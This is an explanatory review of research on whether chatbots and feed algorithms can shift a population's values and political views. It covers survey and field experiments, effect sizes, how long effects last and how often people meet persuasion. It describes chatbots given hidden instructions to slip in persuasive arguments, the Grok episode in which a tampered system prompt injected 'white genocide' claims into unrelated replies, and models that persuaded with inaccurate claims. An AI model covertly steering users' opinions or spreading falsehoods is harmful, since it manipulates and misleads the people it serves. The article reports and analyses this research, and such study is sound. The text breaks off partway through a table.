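# Can technology steer the values and preferences of whole populations?

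## What would it mean to steer a population's values?

Steering a population's values means deliberately changing what its members care about, approve of or want, on a scale that alters the population as a whole. Governments, churches, advertisers and political movements have tried it for centuries, through schools, sermons, newspapers and broadcasts. Conversational AI has revived interest in the subject, because a company that runs a popular chatbot sets the instructions it follows in millions of private conversations at once.

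Some writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, ask whether civilisation would be safer if people wanted different things. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers changing the "distribution of preferences" as one possible defence against technologies that make mass destruction easy. Advocates of moral enhancement would use drugs or other biological means to make people more altruistic or fair. Others fear what governments or AI companies would do with the same power. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses that episode to illustrate the fear that whoever controls a chatbot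 could steer what its users believe.

People who think steering a population's values is feasible, many of whom are alarmed by it, argue that AI makes persuasion so cheap and precise that rulers no longer have to accept public opinion as it is. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, writes that preferences then become "something closer to a choice variable for elites". Sceptics reply that everyday life seldom offers a natural opening for persuasion, as Velez and colleagues conclude about chatbots. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, also report the view, which they call disputed, that values may be too rooted in a society's circumstances for anyone to change them across a whole population.

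### Attitudes, values and preferences

An attitude is a person's evaluation of a particular thing, such as a policy, a politician, a group of people, or the mosquito in the bedroom (an example from Hanel and colleagues). Researchers usually measure it by asking people to place themselves on a scale.

A value is broader and lasts longer than a preference. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by importance. People differ mainly in how they rank them. Nearly everyone cares about both security and freedom, for example, but people disagree about which should give way when the two conflict. Schwartz arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, so concern for other people's welfare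 lies across from the pursuit of power and achievement. Hanel and colleagues review experiments that support this arrangement. When researchers shifted one value, neighbouring values moved in the same direction and opposing values moved in the other. Strengthening one value is therefore likely to weaken another.

A preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y", which can change because the person's beliefs, tastes or values have changed. A change in preference is therefore not always a change in values. For example, someone who wants to keep warm may prefer a load of wood to a crate of bricks. If she learns that the wood is too wet to burn, she may lose that preference while still wanting to be warm as much as before.

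The link between values and attitudes exists, but it is just as loose. In one experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe, attacking the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than attacking affirmative action directly. But a value predicts an attitude mainly among people who see the connection, and people who share a value often mean different things by it. When researchers asked participants in Brazil, India and the UK for situations where equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of abolishing racism. A campaign that made all of them care more about equality could still leave them with quite different views on any given law.

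Changing one attitude also doesn't reliably change related ones. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran survey experiments that changed people's opinion on one issue and then measured their opinions on related issues. They found a significant change on an issue they had not targeted in nine of 144 opportunities, where chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The average spillover was -1.7 per cent of the direct effect, according to the *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, which corrects the printed figure of 1.4 per cent; both are close to zero. Even political elites, whose opinions are much more consistent across issues than other people's, changed their minds one issue at a time. Coppock and Green point to one exception, a study by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also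 changed opinions on gay rights.

So it is worth checking what a study measured before accepting its title. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of some of the acts. Ratings of those acts changed, and the change was still present two weeks later. This result is striking, but it concerns judgements of particular acts. Ratings of the acts that the chatbot had not argued about did not change, and views on punishment did not change consistently. A change in a broad moral standard should have affected both, so in the vocabulary above, the chatbot changed attitudes rather than values.

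### Moving the average, narrowing the spread, emptying the tails

A population has a distribution of views, and someone who wants to steer it could try to change that distribution in several ways. They could try to shift the average, to make people's views more alike whether or not the average changes, or to change the minds of the few people whose views are far from everyone else's.

To see how these can differ, suppose ten people each rate a policy from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support). The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

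| What happens | The ten views | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10, 34, 42, 42, 46, 54, 58, 58, 66, 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone moves up by 10 | 20, 44, 52, 52, 56, 64, 68, 68, 76, 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 50 | 30, 42, 46, 46, 48, 52, 54, 54, 58, 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Only the two outliers move inwards | 34, 34, 42, 42, 46, 54, 58, 58, 66, 66 | 50 | 11.5 |
| Only the middle eight move up by 10 | 10, 44, 52, 52, 56, 64, 68, 68, 76, 90 | 58 | 20.4 |
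| Two camps form | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 50 | 20 |

When everyone moves up by 10, the policy gains a lot of support, but any two people disagree exactly as much as before. When everyone moves halfway to 50, disagreement halves and the mean stays the same. When only the middle eight move, the mean rises by 8 points, but the people at 10 and 90 stay where they are. A campaigner would call this a success because the mean rose, but if the campaign was meant to move those two people, it has achieved nothing.

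The tails of a large population can change without a measurable change in its spread. This is harder to see in a group of ten, where moving two outliers toward the mean also lowers the standard deviation (SD). In a population of a million with a mean of 50 and an SD of 20, moving one person from 90 to 50 changes the mean and the SD by about 0.00004 each, which no survey could detect. That one person may still matter a great deal. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it, is a tail in this sense.

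The last row of the table has the same mean and SD as the first, but the middle is empty. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, complained that research on changing public opinion had concentrated on averages, and proposed also measuring the shape of the distribution. They measured clustering into camps with kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and falls towards -2 as a population splits in two. The starting group has a kurtosis of about 0.3, and the group split into two camps has a kurtosis of -2. A steerer might want such a split. In Kunievsky's model, a ruler who may need to change policy later gains from an evenly divided public, because a small push can then tip the majority.

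The terms in this literature need careful reading. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) separates nine meanings of "polarisation". It uses "spread" for the gap between the two most extreme people and "dispersion" for what the standard deviation measures.

### How researchers measure a shift

If a chatbot's users favour a policy more than other people do, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or people who already liked the policy may have been quicker to start using the chatbot. Comparing opinion before and after an event has a similar flaw, since a big event affects many things at once. Random assignment removes the problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the message, the two groups are alike on average beforehand, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the message.

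Researchers then report the difference in SDs, in percentage points, or in both. SDs allow comparison between studies that used different scales. On the 0 to 100 scale above, where the SD is 20, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. Percentage points measure the change in the share of people on one side of a yes-or-no question. The same effect in SDs can produce different changes in percentage points, depending on where people start. Moving all ten people in the starting group up by 10 points (0.5 SD) raises the number above 50 from five to eight, a gain of 30 percentage points. Moving everyone in the two camps up by 10 points leaves that number unchanged, because nobody crosses 50.

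Velez and colleagues reported results in both units in their experiment on attitudes to universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments when it could moved them by 0.034 SD. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, though the smaller estimate is imprecise.

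Those results differ largely because they come from two kinds of study. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to receive a message and then ask for their views, so the result measures the message's effect on people who receive it. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives, or close to them, so its result also depends on whether the message reaches people at all. Velez and colleagues, for example, paid participants to keep using a chatbot but let them choose what to talk about. If a message moves each person who receives it by 0.4 SD but reaches only one in four, the average shift in the population is 0.1 SD. Survey experiments can also underestimate an effect, since they usually test one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and people may trust a familiar one more.

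An effect size is also less informative about the resulting distribution than it seems. Velez and colleagues had their chatbots argue against each participant's existing view and measured movement in the direction argued, so their 0.36 SD is not a shift in the population's mean. In the ten-person example, it would be about 7 points. If the five supporters came down by 7 and the five opponents went up by 7, the mean would stay at 50 and the SD would fall from 20 to about 15. Someone who wanted everyone to favour the policy would have to argue for it with all ten people, including the supporters, who have less room to move.

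Tails are even harder to study. The experiment by Velez and colleagues had 3,160 participants. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual (Bostrom finds it plausible that the share is higher), a random sample of that size has about a one in three hundred chance of including anyone who does.

### When a shift counts as engineered

Values also change without anyone intending it. Hanel and colleagues, for example, cite a rise in conservation values, such as security and tradition, among young Europeans after the 2008 financial crisis. A shift counts as engineered only if someone both chose its direction and caused it. A ministry that campaigns for tolerance while tolerance is already rising has chosen a direction but may have caused none of the rise. The Grok episode is evidence about a chatbot's output, but it doesn't show whether any user's opinion changed.

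*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which there was a cause but nobody chose the direction. The researchers asked 200 American adults to give advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The chatbots' instructions named no values and forbade recommendations. Even so, the people who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests, chiefly success and power, by 0.37 to 0.51 SD relative to the control group. Unlike Teng and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues measured values, using a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. They found no sign that participants' values had grown more alike, although a study of 200 people could easily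 miss a small convergence.

Random assignment shows that the conversations caused the change, but nobody had chosen "more weight on personal interests" as the goal, so the conversations influenced people without steering them. It would become steering if a company learned of such a change, liked the result, and kept the model as it was for that reason.

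## How far can one conversation with an AI move someone's views?

In survey experiments, talking with a persuasive chatbot for about ten minutes moves people's agreement with a political statement by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that movement fades within months, and most of it is limited to the issue discussed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across all the variations tested, the average difference was 9.4 points. The models argued for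 the same position whatever the participant's initial view, so this is a shift in the average view, unlike the effect that Velez and colleagues measured.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see which differences mattered.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
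| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| The same method applied to leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training that a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. That difference affected persuasiveness more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power (3.2 points). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

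People with few resources can also post-train a model for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made them barely more persuasive.

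Personalisation added less than one point to the models' persuasive effect, despite the common worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. The personalised models knew a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, their age, education and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

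They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the last row of the table. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, an undated working paper, reports an experiment with 838 people that found no significant difference between a chatbot, paid human persuaders and static text on immigration policy. A sample of that size could easily miss a 3-point gap, so the larger experiments deserve more weight. Even so, the advantage of conversation is less certain than the finding that chatbots persuade.

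More persuasive models also made more mistakes. The researchers used a web-searching model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 per cent of them accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

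### Candidates and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could shift people's preferences between candidates before real elections. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then asked participants to rate their preference on a 100-point scale from one candidate to the other. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the 2024 US presidential race, 10.0 in Canada's 2025 election and 9.9 in Poland's.

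These figures compare people who heard opposite arguments, so they aren't directly comparable with the 9.4 points above. Their relative size also depends on how much views varied within each country. American voters clustered so heavily at the two ends of the scale that the standard deviation (SD) was about 42 points, judging by the published regressions. The American gap of 2.9 points was therefore about 0.07 SD, compared with gaps of roughly 0.27 SD in Canada and Poland.

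David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that before these experiments the prevailing view was that changing people's minds about politics is exceedingly difficult. That view rested in large part on research into political advertising. In 2020 Coppock, Hill and Vavreck published 59 randomised experiments on political adverts, and reported in their title that the effects are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". The chatbot effects were substantially larger than those usually reported for advertising, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. But an advert lasts half a minute and reaches people who didn't ask to see it, while participants in these experiments were paid to talk with the AI for several minutes. Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them,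 so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

The fourth experiment was about a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without a strong view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents who heard the case for the measure became 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, while strong supporters who heard the case against it moved only 5.6 points.

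### Who moves most

The size of the effect seems to depend on how settled the question already is. It was smallest for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, who were extremely familiar to American voters, and largest for the psychedelics measure, a much less familiar question. But four experiments can't establish a general rule, and these differed in other ways. In Canada and Poland, for instance, the chatbot discussed the policy issue each participant cared about most, whereas half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities.

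People who start out opposed move further than others, partly because they have more room to move. In the British experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 overall. If opponents move more than supporters, a one-sided campaign narrows the spread of opinion as well as shifting the average, at least among the people it reaches.

There is less evidence on whether prior knowledge protects people from AI persuasion. In the contest between AI and human persuaders described next, AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Because this measures only AI's lead over humans, we can't tell from it how much knowledge reduces AI's own effect.

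### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders argue for the same ten British policies in text conversations with strangers, who did not know in advance whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared each effect with that of a non-political chat. Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2.

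The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. Of the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments, none did better than the AI by more than chance would explain.

Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans. The percentage who switch depends heavily on how many opponents were close to the middle to begin with, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that people's views moved far.

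The researchers tried two ways to close the gap. First, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The second attempt restricted the AI. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken around a minute and a half over each one, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to match the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

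So the AI's advantage came from producing more text in the time available, and coaching can't bring a person up to 294 words a second. But the experiment was conducted in writing, and it didn't test the advantages that a friend, a doctor or a canvasser on the doorstep has over a stranger in a chat window.

### Why facts in bulk seem to work

Both research teams favour the explanation that the right training or instructions make a model put more checkable claims into each conversation, and that people change their opinions because they hear more reasons to agree. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest several ways that more claims could persuade people. Each claim might persuade a little. More claims might make it more likely that at least one convinces a particular person. Or people might take a long list of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Their data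 don't distinguish between these possibilities.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from experiments in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to chatbots instructed to avoid facts and evidence. With these chatbots, the gap between the rival groups was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland.

The British experiments had similar results. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked better than the seven other strategies tested, which included storytelling and appeals to what other people think. Across all eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues slowed the AI down, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned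 and how strong the arguments were also fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

However, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the eight strategies is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. Slowing the AI down changed the length and pace of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the claims may not account for the whole effect. Chatbots that avoided facts also had some effect.

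One comparison in the 2026 results fits the explanation especially badly. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made only four or five. If each doubling in the number of claims had the same effect, the 4.2-point difference between 12 claims and 37 would imply that the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points, but they tied. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or they did something else that worked.

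Whether the claims are true seems to matter little to persuasion. In one condition, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive, so lying doesn't explain why these models persuade people. People also weren't very good at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a conversation partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion.

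### Getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots could change what people do. They assigned each of 14,779 UK adults to one of eight causes at a time, such as electoral reform or protecting trees. To sign a real petition for that cause, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

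Changes in attitude did not predict these changes in behaviour. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix every technique.

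With only fifteen data points, the first result is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.5. The strategies in the second experiment also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a pattern harder to detect. Still, attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US, where a chatbot praising a candidate made that candidate's supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote but had no detectable effect on the other side's intention to vote.

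Much of the change in behaviour is therefore mobilisation, in which people act on views they already hold. A petition can gain thousands of signatures this way without any change in public opinion. The number of signatures is thus a poor measure of success for anyone trying to steer a population's preferences, and someone who only wants signatures may not need to change preferences at all.

The behaviours in these studies required little of participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, for example, gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's effect was three times as large, but giving an extra 21 pence is a much smaller decision than choosing a career, voting or getting vaccinated.

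### One issue, or a value?

Almost all of these experiments measured a person's view of a single policy, candidate or cause. The psychedelics experiment is more informative because Lin and colleagues also asked about related questions. Among people without a strong initial view, the gap between the two groups was 22.7 points on the ballot measure, 16.1 on legalising psychedelics in general and 8.9 on legalising drugs. The gap on cannabis was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

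This is more spillover than the near-zero effect Coppock and Green found. But the questions overlapped, since anyone who becomes more favorable to legal psychedelics has some reason to give a higher answer about drugs in general. If the chatbots had strengthened a broad value such as personal freedom, views on cannabis should have moved too. That test isn't decisive, because cannabis had already been legal in Massachusetts for years and opinions about it may have been harder to shift.

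The importance of facts in persuasion is another reason to doubt that people's values changed. A voter who hears 25 claims about a housing policy may change her mind about the policy without changing her ideas about fairness. Techniques aimed more directly at people's values did poorly in the British experiments. Moral reframing, which presents a policy as an expression of the listener's own moral values, was less persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length, was also less persuasive than the plain instruction.

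Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had slightly more success with the second technique in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. Among 1,108 American adults, an AI-led conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD immediately afterwards, a third of the effect Velez and colleagues found from one openly persuasive conversation.

None of these experiments shows that a single conversation lastingly changed someone's values. Rahman and colleagues measured a change in values, but it was fleeting, and the more lasting change that Teng and colleagues found was in judgements of particular acts.

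### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In Lin and colleagues' work, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers detectably changed how much of it they gave away.

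The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is some evidence against the sceptical view that the original results came from people telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because few would remember to keep doing that for ten months.

The arguments that work best at first may not have the most lasting effects. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for up to 18 weeks after they had discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with GPT-3.5, a much older model. Most of the changes in attitude lasted a week, but only arguments told as stories remained effective after that. The other arguments were moral and emotional, so the study didn't directly compare stories with dense facts.

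Since most of the effect of one conversation disappears, a lasting shift would probably require many conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues do not establish whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, opportunities for persuasion were rare.

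## How much of that effect survives in everyday life?

Outside a survey, hardly anyone sits down for ten minutes with a chatbot whose job is to change their mind. The average effect on a population therefore depends on exposure as well as persuasiveness:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

The formula assumes that the message doesn't indirectly affect the people it misses, for example through friends who pass it on. The first number is close to 100 per cent in survey experiments on AI persuasion, but both numbers are lower in ordinary use.

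### A chatbot that argued only when the subject came up

Velez and colleagues measured both numbers in an experiment. In the summer of 2026 they emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 3,160 took part. They built their own chatbot, let participants import their preferences from whichever AI they already used, and gave them four weeks to get used to the new chatbot.

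Then they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction for its conversations with 1,422 of the participants. If a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two about universal basic income, arguing against the person's existing view. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally.

The researchers chose basic income partly because it is easy to bring up. Economic problems appeared in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the treated participants had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end the share had reached 60 per cent, which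 would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. The other 40 per cent never saw a mention, although the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

The instruction raised people's chance of encountering at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations (SD) by 0.51 gives the effect on the people it reached, which the researchers put at 0.068 SD.

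That is far below the 0.36 SD that one openly persuasive conversation produced, so a lack of opportunities to persuade can't explain the whole gap. If everyone reached had moved by 0.36 SD, the average effect would have been about 0.18 SD. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message reduced it to about a fifth of that.

### Why the message was weak

Length is one likely reason. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, while the chatbot in the openly persuasive conversation wrote 212 words. If people change their minds because they hear many reasons, as the survey experiments suggest, a passing remark should have much less effect.

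The style of instruction seems to have been effective enough to shift opinion. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot a similar instruction to present social media favourably, and paid participants to discuss the topic with it. Participants' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

The effect may also have faded, since many participants encountered the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. It was 0.087 SD among those with an opening in the week before. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

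The effect may also depend on who takes part. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested single conversations about basic income on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The two models used on the platform moved opinion among these participants by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, roughly twice the effect among the registered voters. Regular survey-takers may be more attentive than other people.

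More contact didn't produce a detectably larger effect. The researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would provide. The third with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but showed no sign of being more persuaded. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the extra one would have added only about 0.03 SD. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect a difference that small, and even the overall effect of 0.034 SD is barely distinguishable from zero.

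Some features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would normally be. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the payments and suggested questions created more opportunities to persuade. Other features made it harder. The researchers kept the instruction deliberately mild and didn't train a model to persuade. Participants knew they might meet persuasive material, and four weeks is a short time to come to trust a chatbot. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers in one political direction across many subjects, which would affect far more conversations but give outsiders more chances to notice.

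### The more a chatbot argues, the easier it is to catch

Even with the mild instruction, treated participants were 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more inclined to think it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it. The openly persuasive conversation raised the sense of being persuaded by much more, 1.55 SD.

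In May 2025, the chatbot Grok raised a political topic unprompted. Early on 14 May, someone had changed the instructions for the version of Grok that answers questions on X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a statement from its developer, xAI, printed in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). When one user asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then started discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025).

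The incident lasted a few hours. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review, and promised new checks. xAI then published Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions behind its answers. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

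Grok raised its subject even in reply to unrelated questions, so it avoided the shortage of openings that limited the basic income experiment, but users noticed almost at once. The clumsiest attempts are the most likely to become public, so Grok's failure is weak evidence about how often a subtler attempt would go undetected.

### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

A chatbot has the best opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and in 0.01 per cent the user asked whom or what to vote for.

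These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people reached is higher. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of treated participants' conversations, yet 60 per cent of them encountered it at least once. If election conversations were spread evenly among users, someone who had 100 conversations with Claude would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one being about an election. They surely aren't spread evenly, since some people care much more about politics. Velez and colleagues add that the people who raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

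Political use also rises as a vote approaches. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May 2026, found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20 per cent in states that held primaries in May. On Election Day in November, about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections or voting was about ten times the September figure, but little time remains on Election Day to change votes.

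Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People asked for help deciding how to vote much more often in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters are also least likely to have settled views on those contests, and Lin and colleagues found their largest effect on an unfamiliar ballot measure. A biased chatbot would probably have more influence in such contests than in a presidential race.

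Some voters get direct advice from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. Advice like this helps a voter pursue a goal she already has, so it can change her vote without changing what she wants from politics.

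### Feeds don't have to wait for a question

A social media feed reaches people more easily, because the platform decides what they see next. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that about half the posts in X users' feeds were political. The question is whether changing the selection and order of those posts changes anyone's opinions.

In the summer of 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, while the algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from other accounts. Some participants had been using each feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off.

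Earlier research on Meta's Facebook and Instagram had tested only the second kind of switch. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, part of the same research programme, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political adverts from the feeds of some of their 62,831 participants.

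A third approach is to move particular kinds of posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X with 1,256 participants. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. A browser extension then moved those posts down some people's feeds and inserted more of them into others'.

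| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and current events; no change in partisanship |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
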